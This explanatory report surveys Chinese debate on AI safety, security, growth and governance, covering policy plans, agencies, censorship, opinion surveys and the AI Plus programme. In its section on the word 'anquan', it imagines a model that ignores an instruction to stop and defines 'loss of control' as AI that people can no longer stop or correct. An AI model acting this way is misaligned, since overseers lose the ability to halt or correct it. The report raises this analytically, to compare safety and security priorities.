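# How Chinese views on AI safety, national security, economic development and social governance are diversifying

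## The four issues, the participants and the basic terms

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence. People in China disagree about what the technology is for, how dangerous it is and who should control it, though foreign accounts have often treated the country's approach as a single plan handed down from the top. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, challenged that picture early. In *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, Ding (2018) found that Chinese thinking about AI safety, national security, economic development and social governance was becoming "more diversified and substantive". Social governance is the official term for managing society, from public services and courts to policing and the control of speech. Ding cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions about the long-term course of Chinese AI.

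On safety, researchers at Tencent, the company behind the WeChat app, wanted "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, while other leaders in the field had no patience for regulation or philosophizing. On national security, the open question was whether AI would transform warfare or serve narrower, defensive aims, such as offsetting American strength in the western Pacific. Economic growth was the main motive for developing AI, but Ding warned that the rush of investment could end in a bust. On social governance, the government hoped to use AI to keep order, but worries about privacy were growing, and there were doubts about whether private companies would cooperate with "social credit" schemes for rating how trustworthy citizens are.

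The evidence for these findings was uneven. On safety, Ding cited named experts with different views. At a seminar in November 2017, Shen Weixing, dean of law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that people should embrace AI and not worry about it too much, whereas Li Guobin, head of a communication-law institute, wanted scholars to tackle its legal problems early. On the other three issues, Ding mostly identified open questions.

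### The 2017 AI plan

Ding was writing eight months after the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The year before, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the ancient Chinese game of Go. Two professors who advised on the plan called that match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. The full English text, DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), has goals for three dates:

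| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; world-leading in some uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and a capacity to assess and control AI security |
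| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete body of laws and norms |

The industry targets were steep. One market estimate that Ding used put the whole Chinese AI industry at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, a tenth of the 2020 target for the core industry alone. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) that the core industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which would put it past the 2030 goal five years early. That comparison is loose because the line between "core" and "related" industries was already blurry in 2018.

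All four of Ding's issues appear in the plan. It aims to use AI to drive industrial upgrading and strengthen national defence, and it gives AI an "irreplaceable" role in keeping society stable. It also lists risks, including job losses, invasions of privacy and trouble in international relations.

*The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan as a "wish list" with strong incentives attached. Provincial leaders serve short terms and are promoted on economic results, so they have good reason to back whatever Beijing favours; the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund at about the time the plan came out. The government also named "national champions", assigning self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent, and offered them easier finance and an advantage in bidding for contracts. Otherwise,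 companies and local officials could choose which items to pursue. If China meets a target, mayors and investors may therefore deserve as much of the credit as the planners.

### Turning points since 2017

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, divide the years from the plan to 2025 into four eras. With Xi Jinping's speech of 2026, the turning points are these:

- July 2017: the State Council issues the AI plan, and investment surges under light regulation.
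- 2020 to 2022: the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) cracks down on technology companies and fines Alibaba $2.8 billion.
- November 2022: the American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and Chinese leaders loosen controls to help domestic firms catch up.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model near the world's best, and official confidence returns.
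- July 2026: Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI and speaks against "overstretching" national security.

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in China's earlier AI policy, in which leaders favoured growth when they thought China was behind and reasserted control when they thought it was strong. DeepSeek's success disrupted this cycle because technological confidence rose while the economy stayed weak.

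### Who decides and who advises

The Party holds real power and exercises it partly through commissions of senior leaders that sit above the ministries. Xi, the Party's general secretary and China's president, sets the direction and has the last word, but he and the other top leaders don't usually write rules. Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the State Council issues the big development plans, while almost all AI regulations come from the agencies and ministries below it. The leadership is now paying closer attention to AI, however. Xi attended the country's biggest AI conference for the first time in July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

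Among the agencies, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct control over AI companies. It regulates online content and AI services, and it writes most of the binding rules and enforces them. A company cannot legally launch a public chatbot without filing it with the CAC. The agency is also close to the top leadership, because it serves a Party commission whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff.

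The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has power over funding. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across the government but never announced this publicly. It also runs AI Plus, the 2025 national programme to spread AI through industry, services and government. Sheehan could not establish how well the coordination works and cautions that turf wars inside the Chinese bureaucracy are very hard to follow from outside.

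The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads on industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. China's military, the People's Liberation Army, has small groups in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In 2018 Ding judged that the military's influence was limited and that the central Party apparatus made the final decisions.

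Provincial governments do not make national AI policy, but they have a large say in how money is spent. They publish their own AI strategies, build research parks and use subsidies to compete for companies.

The people who understand the models best have the least authority. State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, study and test AI risks. University experts act as advisers; Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for instance, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. In February 2025 several of these institutions launched a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw hints in one of Xi's speeches that this group may be influencing the leadership, but thought the government backed it mainly to win China a place in international discussions. None of its members can give orders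 to companies. The Asia Society found that, as of mid-2026, China had no single body with both the skill to evaluate the most advanced models and the power to act on the results.

Companies decide what to build and lobby over the rules. Party media cannot make rules either, but officials and executives read them for signals. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the example of Toutiao, a news app that picked stories by algorithm. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief. Within weeks the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran an editorial arguing that the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all the more. The newspaper's website published three more attacks on recommendation algorithms in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three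 weeks. Sometimes, though, such articles explain a decision that officials have already taken.

### How an expert's idea becomes a rule

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel. Events create a problem, and Party ideology shapes how officials see it. Academics, journalists and companies then argue over remedies, and the bureaucracy turns some of these into policy text. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the stages.

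Drafting follows a more regular path. A CAC bureau takes the lead and consults outside specialists, sometimes more than a hundred for one regulation. It may ask a few of them to write parts of the draft. The bureau sends the draft to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes it for comment, revises it and circulates it within the government again before issuing the final version, often with other ministries as co-signatories. Each of these ministries can ask for something in return for signing. China's antitrust regulator probably secured the ban on using algorithms for unfair competition this way.

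The best-documented case of outside influence concerns food couriers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation, based partly on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists, into the delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me, whose algorithms set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them. The article went viral, state media joined the criticism, and within about a year the CAC had written a duty to protect couriers' pay and rest into its regulation on recommendation algorithms. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted this provision. Yet police often detained couriers who led strikes over the same grievances.

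Companies have had mixed results in influencing regulation. In 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", and two years later the CAC used it in a draft regulation, though how the term reached the drafters is unknown. The drafters also adopted Tencent's much wider definition, which included AI-written text, so the company may have helped bring more of its own business under regulation. Lobbying worked better in 2023. The CAC's first draft on generative AI would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, Baidu and other firms lobbied quietly, and the final version was softer.

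Technical standards fill in what the regulations leave vague. TC260, a committee under the CAC, writes many of them, and AI Safety in China reported that it now has a working group for AI safety. New ideas can enter the standards without a new law. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarizes a recent report from the standards system that proposes eight new standards on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Scholars have also drafted whole AI laws. Those drafts have no legal effect, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, but they give an idea of what academics would like to see.

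### *Anquan* and other terms

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (protection against accidents) and "security" (protection against enemies and disorder), so translators have to choose how to render it. DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan uses "safe" in one passage and "secure" in another, and Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, has used "Safety/Security".

The choice matters because the two meanings can call for opposite policies. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that its new model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. For safety, it should tell other developers, including foreign ones, so they can look for the same fault. But a security official may prefer to keep the weakness secret from rivals.

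They can also lead to different tests. A 2025 Chinese standard lists 31 risks and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, notes that violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list. A set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treats the democratization of Taiwan as a threat to national unity. A model could give the approved answer to every such question and still fail to follow an instruction to stop.

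Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for the same difference in official texts from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which words occur close together. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* had more links than any other term, and the words most closely associated with it included "stability", "testing" and "filing". In the American texts, the closest words to "safety" included "robustness" and "reliability". Some of this contrast comes from comparing a Chinese word with two meanings to an English word with one. The official meaning is also changing. Sheehan notes that over the past two years or so the CAC and its technical bodies have begun to deal with cyberattacks, psychological harm and the loss of human control as well as political content.

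A *frontier model* is an AI model about as capable as the best in existence. *General AI*, or AGI, would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run and modify it. The training data may stay private, according to the definition in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Chinese media usually call such models "open source". *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), for example, uses the phrase for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download.

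*Loss of control* (失控) means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan is still under control in this sense, because its developer can retrain it or switch it off.

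## How far public statements show what people in China think

Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese debate comes from speeches, articles and interviews whose authors knew that officials might read them. The disagreements in these sources might be insincere. They might also be sincere but leave out some views, because the people who hold those views cannot publish them or don't dare to.

### The case for listening to experts

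In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing he suspected that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks of AI. Karson Elmgren, who writes about Chinese AI, calls that assumption "quite silly" in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Most of the statements he collected are in Chinese and appeared on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English, so they are unlikely to have been meant to persuade foreigners that China is careful. Their main effect has been on Chinese opinion, since these experts are among the most authoritative people a Chinese layperson will have heard on how AI may affect society.

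Elmgren also argues that experts have "considerable leeway" to comment on their own fields as long as the top leaders have not settled on a position. When an expert raises a danger they could safely have kept quiet about, that is some evidence of what they believe.

Elmgren also cautions that people who know the system well generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent figures sometimes act as mouthpieces, repeating an assigned message whether or not they agree with it. He adds that others may talk about AI safety to place themselves among the world's technical visionaries, which he finds more likely the more recent and limited a person's work on the subject is.

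The argument from leeway also depends on knowing whether the leaders have made up their minds, which outsiders often learn late, as they did with the NDRC's coordinating role. An adviser who heard of such a decision early could seem to be speculating freely while following the official line.

Statements aimed at foreigners can also matter within China. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's AI safety association to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. Some leading Chinese figures attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and some signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Their attendance at the summit helped make safety a legitimate policy topic in China, though a lower priority than economic growth.

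### Control or consent

Elmgren's evidence is about whether the people who speak publicly are sincere. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) focuses more on those who cannot speak, and argues that the country's apparent calm about AI reflects control rather than consent.

Her evidence includes articles that censors removed. In these, some writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, some asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", and others warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Only the warning about creative work was a complaint about AI itself. The writers who wanted foreign tools were asking for more AI, so censorship also hides some enthusiasm for the technology, at least where the best product is American.

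Wang's larger point is that China lacks the organized pressure over AI found in the United States, where digital rights groups, unions, environmental campaigners and parents press companies and the government, and some of them sue. Since Xi came to power in 2012, the Chinese government has crushed independent organizations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. People can still complain online about a fraud or a lost job, but no independent union or rights group can gather their complaints, hire lawyers and keep up the pressure for years. She concludes that experts and citizens can offer views but "do not form independent centers of pressure".

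The food couriers' case partly supports her argument. Outside criticism did change the rules, but the CAC chose the remedy, and couriers who organized on their own behalf risked detention.

Wang cannot show how many people would oppose AI if they were free to. People also have ordinary reasons for liking it, and The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) gives several. Driverless taxis run in more than a dozen Chinese cities, most of the leading chatbots are free, and medical ones help patients avoid long hospital queues. Many people have also seen technology improve their families' lives within a generation or two. The writer Afra Wang's grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time, now shops on her phone and sees delivery drones fly over her flat.

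Some parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. Government control is a reason these parents consent, so it is hard to separate their consent from that control.

### Which criticisms officials tolerate

Critics are allowed to discuss job losses and scams, especially when they present them as matters of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not legally dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken his job, and Wang notes that the public discussed the case widely. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* that the official trade union newspaper warned that 70 million jobs were at risk and called for oversight of algorithms.

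Individuals also speak publicly, as Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer, did under his own name in The Star's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026). His boss had asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders, and two weeks later the company laid him off along with about 160 colleagues.

By the autumn this worry had reached official policy. On 23 October 2026 the State Council told local governments to "exercise prudence" about how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026) writes in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that such a clear instruction from that level is new.

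Even on jobs, the tolerance has limits. State media have compared concern that taxi drivers may lose work to driverless cars with the machine-smashing of the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century. Employers also keep layoffs quiet. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys 'Quiet' Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) describes companies that cut staff gradually rather than through mass layoffs, to preserve stability. A shortage of public complaints about AI layoffs is therefore weak evidence that the layoffs are rare.

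Criticism of state surveillance is far riskier. After the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about a national digital identity scheme, the authorities had her posts deleted and her social media account suspended. Even a joke can attract police attention. During Halloween in Shanghai in 2023, witnesses saw police questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera. The next year, the city confined the celebrations to designated venues.

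Censors may be more likely to tolerate a complaint that invites the government to solve a problem than one that casts doubt on something it is already promoting. This may be a better guide to what is allowed than whether the complaint targets a company or the state, because censors have also removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, which are company products. Enforcement is uneven. A Chinese feminist group drew attention to online tutorials for making sexual deepfakes, but its attempts to have the images taken down failed.

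### Why company founders say so little

Chinese AI executives rarely talk about the future of civilization, which their American counterparts discuss freely. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, seldom gives interviews. When journalists ask Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree why he builds humanoids, he says it makes money.

Yaqiu Wang attributes this reticence to experience. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators and then largely vanished from public view for five years. More recently, the authorities barred executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while investigating its sale to the American company Meta. The government then blocked the sale on national security grounds.

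Ma got into trouble for attacking financial regulation, and the Manus executives for trying to sell the company to a foreign buyer, not for their opinions about AI. But founders who watch such cases learn that independence is dangerous without learning exactly where the limit is, so the safest response is to avoid large questions altogether. Afra Wang describes the resulting division of labour: "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for."

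Founders may also stay quiet for commercial reasons, and they can have influence without speaking publicly, as the lobbying over the 2023 rules on generative AI showed. Outsiders cannot tell from Liang's silence whether he finds advanced AI frightening.

### What opinion surveys add

Surveys reach people who never publish anything. The most widely quoted figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It found that 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. *AI会不会抢走工作？* ("Will AI take our jobs?"; Liu, 2026) reports the results of a newer survey on AI and work by Tencent and Fudan University in Shanghai.

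Two older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. Yi Zeng's Center for Long-term AI (CLAI) and a partner institute, CAIEG, published *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) after an American non-profit called for a six-month halt to training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. *Survey*, published in *China Brief* by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports a poll of students at China's two top universities.

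| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | About 1,000 people in China, online | How do AI's benefits compare to its risks "for you personally"? | 69% benefits greater, 10% risks greater |
| Tencent and Fudan, reported by Liu | Published August 2026 | Sample size not given | Do you worry about AI taking your job? | 54.3% yes |
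| | | | Do you worry about being replaced by someone who understands AI better? | 62.0% yes |
| China Brief | April 2024 | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University | Will AI do more good than harm for society? | 80% agree, 7.5% disagree |
| | | | Would you support a worldwide pause on large-scale AI of at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no |
| CLAI and CAIEG | To 4 April 2023 | 566 people, online | Should training of models stronger than GPT-4 pause for at least six months? | 27% yes, 6% pause all large models, 31% no, 30% a pause would not work |
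| | | | Should ethics, safety and governance rules be mandatory for every large model used in social services? | 91% yes |

It is easy to read too much into the 69%. Separate figures for China from the University of Melbourne and KPMG show that 67% of people were concerned about negative outcomes and 51% had experienced or seen them. Job loss was the top worry in China, or tied for it, whereas people in most countries worried most about cyberattacks or losing human contact. The researchers also asked each respondent about only one of four subjects, chosen at random: generative AI, medical AI, AI used in hiring, or AI in general. The 69% is an average of these answers, so it does not show what people think about autonomous weapons, police cameras or superintelligence.

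The Chinese sample was also more educated and more urban than the population. Three-quarters of respondents had a university education, and 10% were over 65, compared with an expected 17%. Gillespie and colleagues found that differences between countries persisted after they controlled for age and education, but this does not correct for the shortage of rural respondents.

Figures for other countries suggest that censorship cannot fully explain the optimism in China. Nigeria was more optimistic, at 74%. Across the emerging economies in the study, half of respondents thought the benefits were greater, against 38% in advanced economies. China is still well above the average for emerging economies, and censorship may account for some of that difference. The gap with the United States also predates ChatGPT. China Brief cites an Ipsos poll from January 2022 that put China at 78% and the United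 States at 35%.

State media use such results. In September 2026, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cited "a recent survey" with the same 69% figure and attributed Chinese optimism to everyday benefits, stronger legal safeguards and familiarity with rapid change. If this was the KPMG survey, its data were about twenty months old.

Fear of the authorities may also influence what people tell pollsters. The students in the 2024 poll had to supply their WeChat IDs to collect a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. The authors warn that some may have given acceptable rather than honest answers, particularly on the two most political questions. On those, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, both of which match official preferences. Yet the students also ranked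 surveillance and loss of privacy first among the risks of AI, which suggests they were not too frightened to give politically awkward answers.

Sponsors also have interests. Tencent sells AI products, and a finding that workers fear colleagues with better AI skills gives people a reason to learn to use them. But skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on the survey's anxiety index, although they were also more confident of adapting. This suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't simply make people less anxious.

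The wording of a question can matter as much as the sample. In the 2023 survey, about 33% of the 566 respondents supported a pause, counting those who wanted to halt all large models, while 91% supported mandatory safety rules. Even among those who opposed the pause on models beyond GPT-4, 83% backed the rules. The pause question specified a sacrifice and included the answer that a pause would not work. The rules question mentioned no sacrifice, and few people object to "ethics" and "safety" in the abstract. The same survey could therefore be used to report that most Chinese respondents did not support slowing AI down, or that nearly all of them wanted it under binding control.

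### Weighing a statement

A public statement is weaker evidence of what a speaker thinks if the speaker had other reasons to make it. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research who often warns about unsafe systems, is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. He may well be sincere, but the same warning from a scientist with no such commercial interest would be stronger evidence of real concern.

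A statement's audience also matters. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that warns about superintelligence, cites Yi Zeng telling the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. A speech to diplomats shows what a Chinese expert can say abroad. What he tells Chinese engineers and officials in Chinese is a better guide to what he wants China to do, and comparing the two would show whether they agree.

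Where people publish affects what they write and whether it stays online. An article in *Workers' Daily* has passed editors who answer to the Party, so it shows that a topic is permitted and perhaps that some part of the state wants action. A post on a personal account is better evidence of the writer's own opinion, but it may disappear within a day, so someone who searches a year later will find a tamer debate than the one that took place.

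The timing of a statement can show whether the speaker believes it or is following the official line. In 2015, two years before the national AI plan, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote about machines surpassing the human brain, so he was not echoing the plan. An economist who urged caution about AI and jobs before the State Council did so in October 2026 revealed more about their own views than one who followed a week later.

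Finally, a statement tends to be better evidence of what speakers think when they commit resources to it or risk something by making it. Zhou Bowen calls for more work on safety, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he directs, supports one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. Huang has asked for as much investment in handling risks as in development, but Elmgren finds that Huang's academy has not produced much safety research. Lao lost her social media account over what she wrote. An executive who praises AI Plus risks nothing by doing so, and would probably praise it whatever he believed.

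## The case for AI as an engine of growth that the state can govern

The dominant view among Chinese officials and business leaders is that AI can revive the country's growth, and that the government can correct the harms as they appear. They argue, roughly, that China must produce more with each worker because growth is slowing and the population is ageing. They believe AI can raise productivity in almost every industry, and that China has the factories, data and engineers to apply it widely. They also think falling behind would be more dangerous than going ahead.

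### Why China needs a new source of growth

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, describes demand as "sluggish" and the move to new growth drivers as a "formidable" task (English translation: EUCLERA, *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). It also cites demographic change and risks in real estate, local government debt and smaller banks. The plan still aims for GDP per person in 2035 to be double its 2020 level, which requires average growth of about 4.7% a year for fifteen years.

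With housing and local borrowing in trouble, supporters look to technology for growth. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer agrees that widespread use of AI could ease the effects of an ageing population, the property crisis and weak consumer confidence, but fears it could also disrupt society faster than the government can manage.

The official name for this kind of growth is "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力). In Marxism, "productive forces" are the workers, tools and materials a society uses to make things. Xi called on the country to mobilize new quality productive forces during a visit to Heilongjiang province in September 2023, and six months later Premier Li Qiang made them part of the government's top priority for the year, according to Brookings' *Unleashing new quality productive forces*.

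Xi defined the term at a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, in January 2024. According to CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces* (2024), an English version of the official account, these forces arise from technological breakthroughs, better use of resources and industrial upgrading. Their "core sign" is a large rise in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If a factory uses AI to reschedule its machines and makes 1,100 parts a day instead of 1,000 with the same staff and equipment, its total factor productivity has risen. Buying another production line to make the extra parts might not raise it.

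Shi Jianxun, a supporter at Tongji University in Shanghai, says in the speech *Strategic Significance of Accelerating the Development of New Quality Productive Forces* that the definition is deeper than it seems. It does at least provide a test. An AI purchase meets it only if it yields more output than the same money and labour would have yielded before.

### What AI Plus asks for

AI Plus is the main attempt to turn this idea into policy. The State Council (2025) set out the programme in August 2025 and based it on three advantages it believes China has: plentiful data, a complete range of industries and many places to use AI. Health records are an example of the data advantage. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, one firm told a visitor from the Asia Society that it had free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year. He knew of no comparable arrangement in the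 United States or the European Union.

The programme covers six fields:

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI models for research, open scientific datasets, faster routes from laboratory to product |
| Industry | AI in design, production and operations; farm robots and drones; AI agents in finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | Smart cars, phones, home devices and robots; AI assistants and companions |
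| Livelihoods | Virtual teachers, health assistants, help with elder care, training for workers |
| Governance | Automated government paperwork, disaster warnings, public security, control of online content |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology and help for developing countries |

Consumption matters more than its place in the list suggests. If demand is weak, more productive factories may end up with more unsold goods, so the programme also needs products that people want to buy.

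China's headline targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for the country to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The State Council did not define the percentages as shares of the economy using AI, although people often read them that way. Its "smart devices" include phones, cars, computers and wearables, and it did not specify whether the percentages refer to people, households or businesses. China might therefore reach 90% mostly through sales of new phones, while many factories carried on as before.

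The NDRC coordinates the programme, but the order goes to every province and ministry, and each has to adapt it to local conditions. The State Council encourages companies to take part rather than setting quotas, and promises them public money, government contracts, test sites and some tolerance for failed experiments. It also wants propaganda to build a "social consensus" for the programme. A separate plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), provides for 1,000 model companies that others can copy.

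Some local governments have promised more than Beijing asked for. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the south-western city's AI Plus plan, sets targets of more than 70% in 2026, a year ahead of Beijing's deadline, and more than 80% in 2027. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), its plan for the rest of the decade, adds a target of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. The Asia Society's visitor heard that superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. An ambitious AI target helps leaders at least on innovation, and they hope it will also help on jobs and growth.

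### AI in the Five-Year Plan

China's leadership included AI Plus in the Five-Year Plan it issued in March 2026. The plan mentions AI 52 times, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. The previous plan, from 2021, mentioned AI six times.

One of the three chapters on digital technology deals with supply. The planners want a national system for monitoring computing power and directing work to where there is capacity, cheaper computing for small firms, and better datasets for sectors such as energy and health care. They will study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Another chapter, on use, sets the aim of gaining "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". The last, on rules, covers algorithm registration, security assessments, ownership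 of what AI produces, and a system for managing risks throughout an AI product's life, including emergency response.

General AI gets a brief mention, in a passage about "actively exploring pathways" towards it. The government's 2026 work report leaves it out, as the writer Johanna Costigan told DigiChina, and she infers that officials regard it as a longer-term goal. According to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the work report's priorities are faster adoption of smart devices and agents, as well as "large-scale commercial application" in key sectors.

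Banks are supplying part of the money. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, told DigiChina that some large banks were aiming for growth of about 30% in loans to innovative companies. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, though that figure covers all technology, not just AI.

### Why supporters prefer diffusion to a race

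Supporters of AI Plus think that most of the economic gain from AI comes from diffusion, the spread of the technology through the whole economy. A good model used in every mine, warehouse and clinic could add far more to national output than a slightly better one used by only a few software firms. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, argues in the Asia Society's report on the Shanghai conference that Chinese leaders therefore reject the idea that a lead of a few months in the best models will be decisive. They also favour openness, because firms adopt models more readily when they can download and adapt them.

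The emphasis on robots and agents follows from this. An agent can process invoices and a robot can work in a mine, while a chatbot only answers questions. The State Council wants agents used in jobs with labour shortages or high risks, and the Five-Year Plan adds robots, which suits a country with an ageing workforce. Robots also draw on China's strength in manufacturing. Alvin Wang Graylin, the Asia Society's visitor, considers China's advantage in hardware and supply chains durable and sees software as the main constraint.

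Limits on computing power also favor this approach, because they make it hard for Chinese developers to win a race to the single most powerful model. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and people in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading ones. Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad.

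Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that the state can do little to speed up chip engineering but a lot to reduce the waste of existing chips. Only about 28% of Chinese computing runs on shared cloud services, by one state-backed estimate, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Many organizations keep chips in their own small data centres, where nobody else can use them when they are idle. Charles Sun of Yale argues that scarce computing also makes it rational for a firm like DeepSeek to give its models away and compete on efficiency.

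The chip shortage that makes diffusion attractive also makes it more expensive, because every chatbot answer and every step an agent takes uses computing power. An economy full of agents would use an enormous amount. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking thousands of them together, but Graylin found that this helps with training models and does much less to lower the cost of running them.

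China is also still pursuing large-scale computing. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 the country had put into use its first domestically made cluster of 100,000 graphics processors. The preference for diffusion may be partly a response to American restrictions. Loke traces the commitment to openness back to 2018, before the current generation of models, but American sanctions on Chinese technology firms were already shaping policy then. If Washington lifted its controls and Chinese firms still put most of their effort into applications, that would be good evidence that the preference is genuine.

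### Adoption and output in 2025 and 2026

The NDRC puts the penetration of AI in key industries above 80%, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported on 1 December. But that same week Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, said just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The NDRC must be using a looser measure, perhaps counting any use of AI anywhere in an industry. The manufacturing figure is more informative because it is clear what was counted.

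Consumers have adopted AI faster. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, and 76% of users asked it questions. Companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of the year.

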